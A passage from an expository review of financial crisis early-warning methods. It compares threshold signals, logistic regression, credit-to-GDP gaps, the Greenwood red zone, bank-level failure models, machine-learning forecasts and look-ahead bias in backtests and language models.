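An indicator that gave signals at random would score about 1. Edison tried thresholds from the most extreme 10 percent of months to the most extreme 20 percent, and for each indicator kept the threshold with the lowest ratio across all the countries.

This ratio unduly favours very strict thresholds. Suppose one threshold catches 10 percent of pre-crisis months and gives a signal in 1 percent of calm ones, for a ratio of 0.10. Another catches 80 percent and gives a signal in 10 percent of calm months, for a ratio of 0.125. The first ranks better because its ratio is lower, although most governments would surely prefer the second. For most indicators, the best threshold Edison found was the strictest one in the search.

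The choice of measure also changes which indicator looks best. In Edison's sample of 28 countries, the real exchange rate (a currency's value adjusted for inflation at home and abroad) had the lowest noise-to-signal ratio. But it ranked only 15th by the share of crises it signalled at least once, because it gave many signals before some crises and none before others. Weak exports signalled 72 percent of crises.

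In the original 20 countries, signals from the real exchange rate had a precision of 59 percent, but even random signals would have had a precision of about 25 percent. Those countries had 70 crises in 26 years, so about a quarter of all months fell within the 24 months before a crisis.

### Logistic regression

A threshold rule treats an indicator that has just passed the cutoff in the same way as one that is far beyond it. A logistic regression gives every country-year its own probability, and it can combine several predictors. Schularick and Taylor (2012), in *Credit Booms Gone Bust*, used one to test whether credit growth predicted banking crises in 14 advanced economies between 1870 and 2008. Their main equation is

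log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b*₁*g*(*t* − 1) + *b*₂*g*(*t* − 2) + *b*₃*g*(*t* − 3) + *b*₄*g*(*t* − 4) + *b*₅*g*(*t* − 5).

Here *p* is the probability that a crisis begins in year *t*, and *g* is the inflation-adjusted growth of bank loans in each of the previous five years. The constant *a* can differ between countries. The left side is the logarithm of the odds. This keeps the probability between 0 and 1 however fast credit grows, whereas an ordinary linear regression can produce negative probabilities.

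The five coefficients add up to 9.7. Suppose a country has a 4 percent chance of a crisis (odds of 1 to 24), and its loans then grow 7 percentage points a year faster than before for five years. The logarithm of the odds rises by 9.7 × 0.07, or 0.68. This roughly doubles the odds, to about 1 to 12, and raises the probability to 7.6 percent.

Seven points is about one standard deviation of average five-year loan growth in the sample, so a boom of this size is large but not extraordinary. In the linear version of Schularick and Taylor's model, it raised the probability of a crisis in a given year by 2.8 percentage points. That is a substantial increase, since the average probability was just under 4 percent, but a crisis in any given year remains unlikely even after such a boom.

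Most of the effect comes from loan growth two years earlier, which has a coefficient of 7.1. The coefficient for the most recent year is slightly negative, but too uncertain to mean much by itself. Schularick and Taylor take this as a sign that trouble tends to follow when a lending boom starts to slow.

The model's AUC was 0.72. For crises after 1983, it was 0.76 when the model was estimated on the whole sample, but only 0.65 when it was estimated on just the data available before each forecast. Adding an effect for each year to a linear version raised the AUC to 0.95 because crises come in waves, but forecasters can't use this effect because they don't know in advance which years will have a wave.

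The money supply worked fairly well in place of bank loans as a crisis predictor before the Second World War, when money and credit moved together. After the war, banks increasingly funded their lending from sources other than deposits, and a model based on money had an AUC of 0.66, compared with 0.72 for one based on loans.

### The gap between credit and its trend

Regulators have often used a simpler measure, the credit-to-GDP gap, which is the difference between a country's ratio of private credit to GDP and its long-term trend. If credit is 150 percent of GDP and the trend is 138 percent, the gap is 12 percentage points.

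The trend comes from a standard statistical tool called the Hodrick-Prescott filter. Writing *C* for the credit ratio and *T* for its trend, the filter chooses the trend that minimizes

Σ(*C*(*t*) − *T*(*t*))² + *λ* Σ((*T*(*t* + 1) − *T*(*t*)) − (*T*(*t*) − *T*(*t* − 1)))².

The first sum penalizes straying from the data, and the second penalizes changes in the trend's slope. A larger *λ* makes the trend smoother. Economists usually set it to 1,600 for quarterly data on the business cycle, but for the credit gap they use 400,000, so the trend responds only slowly to a boom. The filter is also one-sided, so the trend in each quarter depends only on data up to that quarter, which avoids look-ahead bias.

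*Indicators used in setting the countercyclical capital buffer* (Kalatie, Laakkonen and Tölö, 2015) explains how the credit gap entered European law. The buffer is extra capital that banks must hold when credit grows too fast and can use up in a downturn. European rules made the credit gap the starting point for setting the buffer, but required national authorities to consider other indicators and use judgement.

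Kalatie and colleagues tested about 50 indicators on 28 European Union countries from 1970 to 2012, looking for signals one to three years before a crisis. Measures based on credit relative to GDP worked best. The change in that ratio over three years, or its distance from a five-year moving average, predicted crises as well as its distance from the more elaborate trend. They also recommended watching house prices relative to incomes, and the share of income that borrowers spend on debt payments.

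The gap has two weaknesses. After a long boom and bust, the trend may stay high for years, so credit can grow quickly again before the gap turns positive. The ratio can also rise without any new lending. If GDP falls by 5 percent in a recession and credit doesn't change, a ratio of 150 percent becomes 158 percent and the gap widens.

### The red zone

Greenwood and colleagues also start from credit relative to GDP, but they require asset prices to have risen quickly too. They define one red zone for businesses, based on business debt and share prices, and another for households, based on household debt and house prices. A country is in a red zone if its debt growth over the past three years is in the top fifth of the sample and its asset-price growth is in the top third.

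| Version | Rise in debt over three years | Rise in asset prices over three years, after inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Business | More than 9.0 points of GDP | Shares up by more than about 30 percent |
| Household | More than 7.6 points of GDP | House prices up by more than about 14 percent |

They applied these rules to 42 countries between 1950 and 2016. About 40 percent of red-zone years were followed by a crisis within three years, compared with about 7 percent of normal years, when neither debt nor asset prices had grown unusually fast. The next table gives the probability of a crisis within three years for every combination of business debt growth and share-price growth.

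| Share-price growth | Debt growth in lowest fifth | Second fifth | Third fifth | Fourth fifth | Highest fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest third | 4.2% | 4.9% | 4.1% | 7.1% | 19.3% |
| Middle third | 3.5% | 5.3% | 8.0% | 9.5% | 19.4% |
| Highest third | 11.5% | 9.3% | 11.1% | 19.3% | 45.3% |

Fast growth in debt is much more dangerous when share prices are soaring too. When debt is growing slowly, fast growth in share prices does little harm.

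Crises also usually came more than a year after a business alarm. The chance of a crisis was 13 percent within one year of the alarm, 27 percent within two, 45 percent within three and 48 percent within four. No business alarm was followed by a fall in GDP of 2 percent or more in the next year, but 40 percent were followed by one within four years. A government that saw the alarm would usually have had time to act, but the alarm would have seemed wrong for a year or more.

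### How each measure counts the alarms

The table below shows the accuracy of both versions of the red zone. It also includes a looser rule, which raises an alarm when a country is in either zone, and a stricter rule, which raises one only when the country is in both.

| Measure | Business | Household | Either | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 34 of 75 alarms (45.3%) | 42 of 114 (36.8%) | 61 of 170 (35.9%) | 15 of 19 (78.9%) |
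| True positive rate | 20 of 50 crises (40.0%) | 21 of 44 (47.7%) | 32 of 50 (64.0%) | 7 of 44 (15.9%) |
| True negative rate | 1,077 of 1,208 non-crisis years (89.2%) | 897 of 1,063 (84.4%) | 969 of 1,231 (78.7%) | 1,010 of 1,040 (97.1%) |

The business version has 34 correct alarms but 20 predicted crises because precision counts every correct alarm, while the true positive rate counts each crisis once.

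The true negative rate is the share of non-crisis years, meaning years in which no crisis began, that had no alarm in the previous three years. The business version gave only 41 false alarms, but 131 non-crisis years had an alarm in the previous three years. This is because a single alarm can affect three later years, and even a correct alarm counts against the model. Denmark's business alarms of 2005, 2006 and 2007 correctly warned of its 2008 crisis, but they also count against the model in 2006, 2007, 2009 and 2010, when no crisis began.

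As a result, the formula that links precision to the other two rates gives the wrong answer here. With a true positive rate of 40 percent, a true negative rate of 89.2 percent and a base rate of 4 percent, it gives a precision of 13 percent, but the actual precision is 45 percent. A crisis began in 20 of the 151 country-years within three years after an alarm, or 13 percent. The formula therefore gives the chance that a crisis begins in a single one of those years, while the actual precision is the chance that one begins at any time in the three years.

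### What asset prices add to credit growth

These results look much stronger than Schularick and Taylor's. When Greenwood and colleagues repeated that kind of analysis on their own data, a one-standard-deviation increase in the growth of private debt raised the three-year crisis probability by only 5.3 percentage points, while being in the business red zone raised it by 38 points. Greenwood told Harvard Magazine that with credit growth alone, "you miss an enormous number of crises" and also predict many that never happen.

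Extreme debt growth alone, however, accounts for nearly half of the difference. The three-year probability is 12 percent for the whole sample and about 27 percent for the highest fifth of debt growth, averaged over all levels of share-price growth. Adding the share-price condition raises it to 45 percent.

The AUCs are also closer than the headline results suggest. When Greenwood and colleagues varied the red zone's cutoffs, the business version reached 0.74 and a combination of the two sectors reached 0.77, compared with Schularick and Taylor's 0.72. The comparison is rough because the samples and forecast horizons differ, but it suggests that the red zone is mainly useful for identifying a small group of very dangerous years, and that it ranks the remaining years only a little better than credit growth does.

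One plausible reason asset prices improve the warnings is that they help separate dangerous credit booms from sound ones. Richter, Schularick and Wachtel point out that many credit booms do not end in a crisis, and that some are a sensible response to better economic prospects. Greenwood and colleagues argue that when debt and asset prices surge together, lenders have probably become more willing to lend. This explanation is incomplete, because better prospects would also raise share prices.

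Business and household booms coincide surprisingly rarely. Only 19 country-years were in both red zones, including Japan in 1988 and 1989 and Spain and Iceland from 2005 to 2007. A crisis followed within three years in 15 of the 19, a precision of 79 percent, but that estimate is uncertain because those 15 country-years preceded just seven crises.

### Tests of the red zone

Greenwood and colleagues first set their cutoffs using the full sample. When they recalculated them each year from 1973, using only data up to that year, the increase in the probability of a crisis within three years fell from 38 to 34 percentage points for businesses and from 30 to 24 for households. Look-ahead bias therefore seems to explain a small part of the result.

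Booms cluster in time, which is a harder problem. Business alarms were most common from 1983 to 1989, 1997 to 1999 and 2004 to 2007, so the 75 alarms are far from independent. If they were independent, the 95 percent interval around the 45 percent precision would run from 34 to 57 percent. Allowing for links between countries and years raised the standard error of a closely related estimate by 80 percent. The same increase here would widen the interval to between about 25 and 66 percent, and even the lower end is well above 7 percent.

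The share of countries in the red zone can also help predict a crisis. When Greenwood and colleagues added it to their model, the fit improved a great deal. Germany was far from the red zone in 2007, but about a third of the other countries were in it, and the model put Germany's chance of a crisis within three years at 37 percent. Germany's crisis came in 2008. However, the sample contains only a few worldwide booms, and the one before 2008 probably has a large influence on the estimate.

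However, the red zone results hold without the 2008 crisis. When Greenwood and colleagues ended the data in 2000 and made their last forecast in 1996, the results for businesses barely changed, and those for households became stronger.

Greenwood and colleagues then used cutoffs based only on data from before 2000, which weakened the results somewhat. Debt had grown more slowly in those years, so the cutoff for business debt fell from 9.0 to 6.7 points of GDP. The cutoff for share prices fell from about 30 to 25 percent. They attribute the weaker results to these lower cutoffs, because they also capture milder booms. That is probably right, but a forecaster in 2000 would have had to use the lower cutoffs, and should therefore have expected somewhat less accuracy than the main results imply.

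The forecaster would also have needed patience, because the United States was in the household red zone from 2002 to 2006 and its crisis did not begin until 2007. At a three-year horizon, the alarms of 2002 and 2003 therefore count as false. The household model's measured performance was getting worse just before 2008, as alarms accumulated in several countries and no crises had followed.

Minsky and Kindleberger described booms in credit and asset prices in the 1970s, and a 2002 study by Claudio Borio and Philip Lowe, which Greenwood and colleagues cite, had already combined the two. This makes it less likely that economists chose these variables only because they had seen 2008. Other cutoffs also gave similar results, so the findings don't depend on using the 80th percentile.

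The household version may not work in developing countries. Being in the red zone raised the probability of a crisis there by only 2 percentage points, compared with 30 in developed countries. The estimate for developing countries comes from 106 country-years in places where few households could borrow, so it is weak evidence either way. The business version worked about equally well in both groups.

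### Predicting failures from bank accounts

None of these models can identify which banks are in danger. *Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) predicts failures bank by bank, using the balance sheets of about 37,000 American banks between 1863 and 2024, of which more than 5,000 failed.

Research has found two main warning signs of bank failure. The first is weak solvency, which means the bank has little shareholder money or retained profit left to absorb losses. The second is heavy use of noncore funding, such as time deposits and wholesale borrowing, which costs more than ordinary deposits and is withdrawn sooner when a bank looks risky. Loan losses typically rose for several years before a bank failed, often after a period of rapid lending.

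The two signs are most informative together. Liberty Street Economics' *Why Do Banks Fail?* (2024) reports how often banks in the worst 5 percent on both measures failed within three years.

| Period | Chance of failure within three years |
|---|---|
| 1865–1904 | 14% |
| 1929–1934 | 42% |
| 1959–2023 | 26% |

These probabilities are ten to twenty times as high as the average bank's. Still, most of the worst-looking banks survived for at least three years, even in the Great Depression.

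Correia and colleagues report an AUC of 0.86 for predicting bank failures within a year in the data from before federal deposit insurance, and between 0.90 and 0.95 in the modern data. The out-of-sample results were nearly as good. These results are far better than those of any of the country models, but predicting bank failures is also easier, because a bank a year from failure usually has visible losses, whereas a country three years from a crisis may be in a boom. Correia and colleagues also had data on thousands of failures, while Greenwood and colleagues had 50 crises.

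Forecasts for individual banks can also predict national waves of bank failures. Suppose a country has 1,000 banks, of which 900 have a 0.5 percent chance of failing next year and 100 have a 15 percent chance. Adding up the probabilities gives 19.5 expected failures, or about 2 percent of banks. If losses push another 200 banks into the risky group, the expected number rises to 48.5, or nearly 5 percent.

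Correia and colleagues forecast the US bank failure rate for each year using only information from earlier years. Their forecasts explained 40 percent of the year-to-year variation in that rate. Much of the surge in failures during the Great Depression and in 2009 and 2010 was predictable from weak banks and a weak economy.

Bank failures that involved runs were as predictable from the previous year's accounts as those that did not. This weakens the argument that crises are unpredictable because withdrawals prompt more withdrawals. If runs hit healthy banks at random, the accounts would be little help in predicting which banks would fail. Correia and colleagues conclude that most runs brought down banks that were already insolvent, and that depositors were often slow to notice the danger.

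The bank-level method has limits as a warning of a national crisis. It counts failures, so a hundred small rural banks matter more than one giant bank. A one-year warning also comes too late to restrain a boom, though it may give regulators time to make banks raise capital. Measures based on bank accounts can also miss new kinds of weakness. Liberty Street Economics measures funding risk in the modern period by the share of time deposits, but Silicon Valley Bank's main weakness was uninsured deposits, most of which customers could withdraw at any time.

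Some economists have instead added up banks' accounts for whole countries. Pietrzak (2021), in *Can Financial Soundness Indicators Help Predict Financial Sector Distress?*, found that when a banking system's assets exceeded 8.3 times its core capital, the signal correctly detected tight financial conditions one to three years ahead 80 percent of the time. Tight conditions are not necessarily crises, because Pietrzak defined them as the worst tenth of each country's history, so even a country whose banks were never in trouble has some.

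### Choosing the alarm threshold

All these models require someone to decide how much risk should trigger an alarm. Schularick and Taylor leave that choice to policymakers, noting that the threshold should be lower if missed crises do more harm, and higher if false alarms do more harm or crises are rarer.

Greenwood and colleagues suppose that a crisis costs 150 percent of a year's GDP, and that a government can reduce the damage by 30 percent if it acts early, for instance by making banks hold much more capital. Acting early saves 45 percent of a year's GDP if a crisis is coming. If none is coming, it lowers GDP by 1 percent for two years, a total cost of 2 percent of a year's GDP.

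The table applies these costs to 1,000 country-years with 40 crises, using the accuracy rates of several alarm rules. The yellow zone is Greenwood and colleagues' looser criterion, which requires debt growth in the top two fifths and asset-price growth in the top two thirds. The last two columns give the total net gain as a percentage of one year's GDP, first with the 150 percent cost and then with 32 percent, the mean four-year output loss in Laeven and Valencia's data.

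| Alarm rule | Crises with a warning | Non-crisis years with a warning | Net gain if a crisis costs 150% of GDP | Net gain if a crisis costs 32% of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never act | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both red zones | 6 | 28 | 231 | 6 |
| Business red zone | 16 | 104 | 512 | −55 |
| Either red zone | 26 | 204 | 743 | −163 |
| Either yellow zone | 33 | 565 | 345 | −816 |
| Always act | 40 | 960 | −120 | −1,536 |

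With the higher cost, the best rule is to act when a country is in either red zone. Loosening the threshold from red to yellow catches about 7 more crises but also adds warnings in 361 non-crisis years, so a crisis began in only 2 percent of the added years. Acting is worthwhile only when the chance of a crisis that year is above 2 / (2 + 45), or 4.3 percent.

That calculation is about the additional alarms, so the average precision of all the alarms can be misleading. At the best threshold, the average precision is 31 percent. A country that has only just crossed that threshold has a lower chance of a crisis, and acting can still be worthwhile. Greenwood and colleagues use the average as the cutoff instead. They say that with these costs, a government should act once the chance of a crisis within three years passes 31 percent.

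With the lower crisis cost, almost no rule is worth using. Acting would save only 9.6 percent of GDP in a crisis, and even the strictest rule brings almost no gain. Greenwood and colleagues chose 150 percent because many studies find that output never returns to its old path, so the losses continue for decades. Their case for early action depends heavily on these lasting losses. If part of the apparent loss is the end of an unsustainable boom, the best threshold is stricter than they suggest.

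They conclude that doing nothing makes sense only if early action would reduce the damage by about 2 percent or less. This figure comes from one end of a smooth curve they fitted to their results, where the rules would have caught about five of the 50 crises. For the strictest rule in the table, acting breaks even when it reduces the damage by about 6 percent. The difference between 2 and 6 percent could matter because nobody has a reliable estimate of how much damage early action prevents.

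A government can set more than one threshold. Greenwood and colleagues suggest mild measures when a country enters the yellow zone and stronger ones in the red zone, because a precaution that does little harm can be worthwhile even when most alarms are false. Tighter lending rules do less harm when nearly everyone has a job than when unemployment is already high, so the same indicator reading could justify action in one year and not in another.

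## Machine learning with few crises to learn from

Greenwood and colleagues chose the combination of debt and asset prices before they tested it. Machine-learning methods search through many predictors for such combinations, which helps when nobody knows which ones matter. But a flexible method will also find combinations that came before crises only by chance, and the fewer crises there are in the data, the more often this happens.

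### How trees and forests split country-years

A decision tree sorts country-years with a series of yes-or-no questions. The algorithm tries every predictor and every cutoff, and keeps the split that best separates pre-crisis years from calm ones. It then repeats the search within each of the two groups. The forecast for a new country-year is the share of pre-crisis years in the final group it falls into.

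The table below shows 400 imaginary country-years, 24 of which came shortly before a crisis. The two predictors are credit growth and the yield curve, which is the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates. Long-term rates are usually higher, which makes the curve steep. The curve is flat when the two rates are about equal and inverted when short-term rates are higher.

| | Steep yield curve | Flat or inverted yield curve |
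|---|---|---|
| Slow credit growth | 4 of 200 (2%) | 2 of 100 (2%) |
| Fast credit growth | 3 of 60 (5%) | 15 of 40 (37.5%) |

The tree splits first on credit growth, because 18 percent of the fast-growth years preceded a crisis, compared with 2 percent of the slow-growth years. It then splits the fast-growth years by yield curve, but not the slow-growth years, where the yield curve makes no difference. This is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one predictor depends on the value of another.

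A plain logistic regression gives each predictor a single effect on the odds of a crisis, regardless of the values of the other predictors. Fitted to this table, it would put the risk at 32 percent instead of 37.5 in the most dangerous group, and at 9 percent instead of 5 when credit growth is fast and the curve is steep. These errors are fairly small because the regression multiplies the two effects on the odds, so it already assigns the combination an especially high risk. Its AUC would be exactly the same as the tree's.

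The regression does much worse when risk is high at both ends of a scale, for example if crises tended to follow both very low and very high interest rates. An economist can add terms for such patterns, but has to think of them first.

A single tree can change a lot when a few observations change. A random forest reduces this problem by averaging hundreds of trees. Each tree trains on a random draw of the country-years, in which some appear several times and others not at all. At each split, the algorithm considers only a few randomly chosen predictors. The trees therefore make different mistakes, which partly cancel out. A variant called extremely randomized trees also draws the possible cutoffs at random.

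### Why 50 crises is a small training set

Bluwstein, Buckmann and colleagues (2021), in *Credit growth, the yield curve and financial crisis prediction*, used the Macrohistory Database, one of the longest sources available, which covers 90 crises in 17 countries between 1870 and 2016. They excluded the world wars, the later years of the Great Depression, the aftermath of each crisis and all years with missing figures, which left 49 crises. They labelled the two years before each crisis as pre-crisis, a total of 95 years out of 1,249.

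A tree that splits three times in a row has up to eight final groups, with an average of about six crises in each. The 12 predictors in the study can form 66 pairs and 220 sets of three, so some combinations are bound to look dangerous by chance. If a final group contains five country-years and three of them preceded a crisis, the tree's forecast is a 60 percent chance of a crisis. But the 95 percent interval for the true probability runs from 15 to 95 percent, even if the five cases are independent.

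Crises in different countries often aren't independent observations, because crises come in waves. Bluwstein and colleagues date the global financial crisis to 2008 in 15 of their 17 countries. Quarterly data doesn't help much. It gives more pre-crisis rows for each crisis, but neighbouring quarters are nearly identical.

A model overfits when it captures chance patterns in its training data, so that it fits those data very well but predicts new data badly. A regression with 12 predictors can overfit too, but it has only 13 numbers to estimate, while a forest can have thousands of splits.

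### Two studies that disagree

Bluwstein and colleagues found that most machine-learning methods beat logistic regression. Beutel, List and von Schweinitz found the opposite in *An evaluation of early warning models for systemic banking crises* (2018). They used quarterly data on 15 advanced economies from 1970 to 2016, with 22 crises and ten predictors, and tried to predict crises five to 12 quarters ahead.

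The two studies tested their models differently. Bluwstein and colleagues used cross-validation for their main results. They divided the country-years at random into five groups, trained each model on four and tested it on the fifth, then rotated the groups. Beutel and colleagues used a recursive test, which imitates real forecasting. They trained each model on the data up to a given quarter, made a forecast, then moved forward one quarter and repeated the process. Bluwstein and colleagues also ran a recursive test as a check.

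The table gives the AUCs. A support vector machine draws a curved boundary between pre-crisis and calm observations. A neural network passes weighted sums of the predictors through one or more layers of calculation. The nearest-neighbours method finds the most similar observations in the training data.

| Model | Bluwstein and colleagues, cross-validation | Bluwstein and colleagues, recursive, 1946–2016 | Bluwstein and colleagues, recursive, 2004–2016 | Beutel and colleagues, recursive, 2005–2016 |
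|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Single decision tree | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.54 |
| Random forest | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Extremely randomized trees | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.87 | – |
| Support vector machine | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| Neural network | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.87 | – |
| Nearest neighbours | – | – | – | 0.37 |

In cross-validation, machine learning outperformed regression by enough to matter. With the threshold set to catch 80 percent of pre-crisis years, the extremely randomized trees gave false alarms in 18 percent of calm years, compared with 31 percent for the regression. These rates imply that about 27 percent of the trees' warnings were correct, compared with 18 percent of the regression's.

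Most of this advantage disappeared in the recursive test. The machine-learning models were still slightly ahead on average, but no difference between models was statistically significant. From 2004 onwards, the regression scored a little higher than the random forest. Both studies therefore suggest that logistic regression is hard to beat in recursive tests that cover roughly the same years.

The random forest probably did so much worse in Beutel and colleagues' study than in Bluwstein and colleagues' (an AUC of 0.52 compared with 0.85) because it had less training data. Beutel and colleagues' first forecasts relied on only 13 past crises, eight of which had begun between 1987 and 1991, whereas Bluwstein and colleagues could train on crises going back to the nineteenth century. The type of test does not explain the difference in performance.

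Results within each study support this explanation. When Bluwstein and colleagues restricted their data to years with separate figures for business and household loans, only 52 pre-crisis years remained, and the random forest and the regression tied at 0.83, even in cross-validation. With just three predictors, for credit, house prices and share prices, Beutel and colleagues' regression scored 0.74 and their forest 0.73. With all ten, the regression improved to 0.85 and the forest fell to 0.52. The additional predictors contained useful information, but they also gave the forest many more chances to fit accidental patterns.

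The forest scored 0.999 on the data used to train it. A near-perfect training score is normal for a random forest, but the score on new data was barely better than guessing. The settings may have made this worse, because Beutel and colleagues' tuning procedure allowed each split to consider nine of the ten predictors, which probably made the trees too similar for averaging to help much.

The choice of predictors may also matter. In Bluwstein and colleagues' models, the most important predictors were the average yield curve and average credit growth in other countries, followed by the domestic yield curve and domestic credit growth. Of these four, Beutel and colleagues included only domestic credit. Leaving out the other three could have made the random forest less accurate, though the regression did well without them.

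Beutel and colleagues tested their models on only nine crises, nearly all from the same wave, so their result mainly shows which models trained on earlier crises could have predicted 2008. The regression gave warnings in 45 of the 60 pre-crisis country-quarters and the forest in only ten, though both gave a similar number of false alarms. The regression's score fell to 0.71 when the researchers measured most predictors by their growth instead of their distance from trend, and to 0.77 when they used Laeven and Valencia's crisis dates, but it still beat the forest both times.

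A forecaster with a few decades of data should therefore start with a regression, and replace it only if another model does clearly better in a recursive test. Flexible models can still help find patterns. Bluwstein and colleagues found that most crises came when domestic credit was growing fast and yield curves around the world were flat or inverted. They also found that credit growth in other countries had almost no effect at low or moderate levels but a strong one at high levels. A researcher could add either pattern to a regression and test it on later data.

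### Newer comparisons

More recent studies have also reached different conclusions. In *A Horse Race of Machine‐Learning Methods to Predict Banking Crises*, du Plessis compared 13 machine-learning methods on four decades of quarterly data from 19 advanced and emerging economies. Random forests predicted best overall, including in recursive tests on later periods. But the best method varied by country, which could reflect real differences between economies or the small number of crises in each one.

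Bei and Zhu (2026) reached the opposite conclusion with monthly American data in *Forecasting Financial Crises with Public Macro-Demographic Indicators*. Their best models were logistic regressions with a penalty on large coefficients, which limits overfitting. In the final test, the best regression had an AUC of 0.91 at a six-month horizon and 0.94 at 12 months. A neural network designed for sequences scored 0.64 and 0.32 at the same horizons.

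Bei and Zhu use "crises" in their title to mean American recessions. Only seven began between 1971 and 2020, and most did not involve a banking crisis. Bei and Zhu's results support the view that simple models do better when there are few events to learn from, but provide little evidence about predicting banking crises.

*Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Economic Crisis Prediction and Early Warning* (2026), a review of 47 studies, concludes that random forests and similar methods consistently outperform logistic regression. It calls Bluwstein and colleagues' cross-validation result, not their recursive test, the most compelling evidence. The review also acknowledges that the studies are nearly impossible to compare rigorously because their crisis definitions, data and measures of accuracy differ so much.

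### Tests that make models look too good

Cross-validation can exaggerate accuracy when a random split puts crises from the same international wave in both the training and the test data. Bluwstein and colleagues measured this effect by testing their best model with four kinds of split.

| How they split the data | AUC of extremely randomized trees |
|---|---|
| Completely at random | 0.91 |
| Both pre-crisis years of one crisis kept together (their main test) | 0.87 |
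| All countries in the same year kept together | 0.88 |
| Both rules at once | 0.77 |

The strictest split lowered the score mostly because the model could no longer use some countries' experience of 2008 to predict the same crisis in others, which a forecaster in 2006 couldn't have done either. The model beat logistic regression by at least 0.04 under every split, so leakage doesn't explain all of its advantage in cross-validation.

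A predictor can also reveal the answer by identifying the year. Bluwstein and colleagues first considered measuring global credit growth as one average for all countries. Every country would then have had the same figure in 2007, which a flexible model could have used to identify that year. To test this, they shuffled the averages among the years, which removed their economic meaning. A model using only the shuffled figures still had an AUC of 0.82, as good as the logistic regression with all 12 real predictors. They solved the problem by leaving each country out of its own global average, so the figure differs slightly between countries.

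Revised statistics cause a different kind of look-ahead bias. The first official estimate showed American GDP falling at an annual rate of 3.8 percent in the last quarter of 2008, but later revisions put the fall at more than 8 percent. A model tested on today's figures uses information that nobody had in early 2009. Bluwstein and colleagues used the Macrohistory Database as it stood in January 2019, even for forecasts of the 1950s.

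Estimated trends change too. Rochelle Edge and Ralf Meisenzahl, in *The Unreliability of Credit-to-GDP Ratio Gaps in Real Time* (2011), found that later revisions to the American credit gap were as large as the gap itself, mainly because new data changed the estimated trend, not because statisticians had corrected the old figures. Beutel and colleagues avoided most of this problem by using a one-sided trend. They also left out training observations whose outcomes a forecaster would not yet have known. But they took their crisis dates from a database published in 2017, which a forecaster in 2005 could not have used.

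Researchers can also overstate accuracy by trying many models and reporting the one that does best on the test data. Suppose someone tests 20 models with no predictive power on 250 country-years, of which ten are pre-crisis. Each model's AUC will be 0.5 on average, with a standard error of about 0.09. If the models' errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 0.67 on average, slightly better than Schularick and Taylor's out-of-sample forecasts of crises after 1983.

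The usual safeguard is to choose a model with one set of data, called validation data, and test it once on another. Bei and Zhu's abstract highlights an AUC of 0.99 at an 18-month horizon, from one of the penalized regressions, but the same model scored only 0.68 in validation. The neural network scored highest of their seven models in validation, at 0.87, but only 0.66 in the final test. A forecaster who had to choose before seeing the final results would probably have picked the neural network.

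Bluwstein and colleagues chose most of their models' settings using only the training data, which avoids this problem. But in the recursive test, they tried two ways of balancing crisis and calm years and reported the better score for each model. This probably makes these scores slightly too high.

### Language models trained on the outcome

A researcher who trains a random forest decides which years it learns from, but a ready-made language model has usually been trained on a large amount of text written after the crisis it is supposed to predict. If someone gives it data from 2006 and asks for the chance of an American banking crisis, it may answer correctly because its training text included histories of 2008.

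Suproteem Sarkar and Keyon Vafa demonstrated the problem in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models* (2024). When they gave a language model transcripts of late-2019 calls between companies and investors and asked it to predict the risks the companies would face, some of its answers mentioned Covid-19.

Telling a model to ignore later events does not work reliably. In *The Memorization Problem* (2025), Alejandro Lopez-Lira, Yuehua Tang and Mingyin Zhu found that language models could recall exact past values of some economic statistics, even when instructed to use only earlier information. Removing names and dates didn't solve the problem either, because the models could often work out the missing details from context. For example, most economists, and probably a language model, would recognize Iceland from a description of a small island country whose three big banks had grown to many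 times its GDP.

A researcher could limit a model's tests to events that happened after its training data end. That works for share prices, which provide new data every day, but it hardly works for banking crises, which have been very rare since 2020.

Another option is to train models only on older text. In *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025), Songrun He and colleagues built a series of models, each trained only on text available up to a certain date. These models are much smaller than the leading ones, so they may fail to detect things that a current model would. A forecaster who wants to use a leading model can record its crisis probabilities now and check them later, but at the recent rate of crises, learning much this way would take many years.

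### Forecasts from text

Researchers can also use a language model only to read and score documents and leave the forecast to a statistical model. In a study described in the 2026 review, Filippou and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland used a language model to measure the tone of the Beige Book, the Federal Reserve's regular report on economic conditions in its 12 districts. Differences in tone between districts helped predict recessions in a way that the national average did not.

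Matteo Aquilina and colleagues at the Bank for International Settlements, an organization owned by central banks, combined a neural network with a language model to try to predict disruption in the currency market 60 working days ahead. Their paper, *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence for Monitoring Financial Markets* (2025), measures disruption as the gap between the yen a euro buys directly and the yen it buys when exchanged for dollars first. This gap is normally close to zero, so a persistent one means that the market is working badly.

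The neural network makes the forecast from market data and gives each input a weight that changes over time. When the predicted risk rises, the researchers use the most heavily weighted inputs to tell a language model what to look for in the news. The language model suggests explanations for the increase but does not set the probability, which limits the harm from anything it has memorized. This approach also has daily data to learn from. But a badly functioning currency market is a much smaller event than a banking crisis, and predicting one doesn't necessarily help predict the other.

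### The *Economist* bubble index

In November 2026, economists at London Business School and Cambridge published a bubble index based on 170 years of articles in *The Economist*. In *New research suggests AI bubble bursting and to expect major market collapse*, Grotteria and Othen (2026) put the probability of a bubble in AI stocks at 97 percent.

According to *Academics Say AI Bubble May Be Bursting at This Exact Moment* (Wilkins, 2026), the index uses a language model, which processed about 796,000 articles, identified about 468,000 that substantively discussed financial markets, and scored each of these for signs of speculation. Three statistical models then turned the scores into bubble probabilities for dates up to September 2026.

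Only one of the three models estimated the probability of an AI bubble at 97 percent. Sputnik's *研究：AI金融泡沫概率最高达97%* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency, says that the other two gave about 40 percent, which is still high by historical standards but makes a bubble less likely than not. Because the models differ so much while using the same articles, 97 percent is better read as the top of a range than as the study's forecast.

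Financial journalists also give many false alarms, which the researchers call "crying wolf". According to Sputnik, the articles implied an average 20 percent chance of a major crash within six months, but crashes followed only 5.7 percent of the time. The researchers therefore look at whether warnings are unusually strong by the magazine's own standards. Sputnik reports that a crash followed whenever the index rose above 40 to 50 percent. The two lower estimates for AI stocks are at the bottom of that range.

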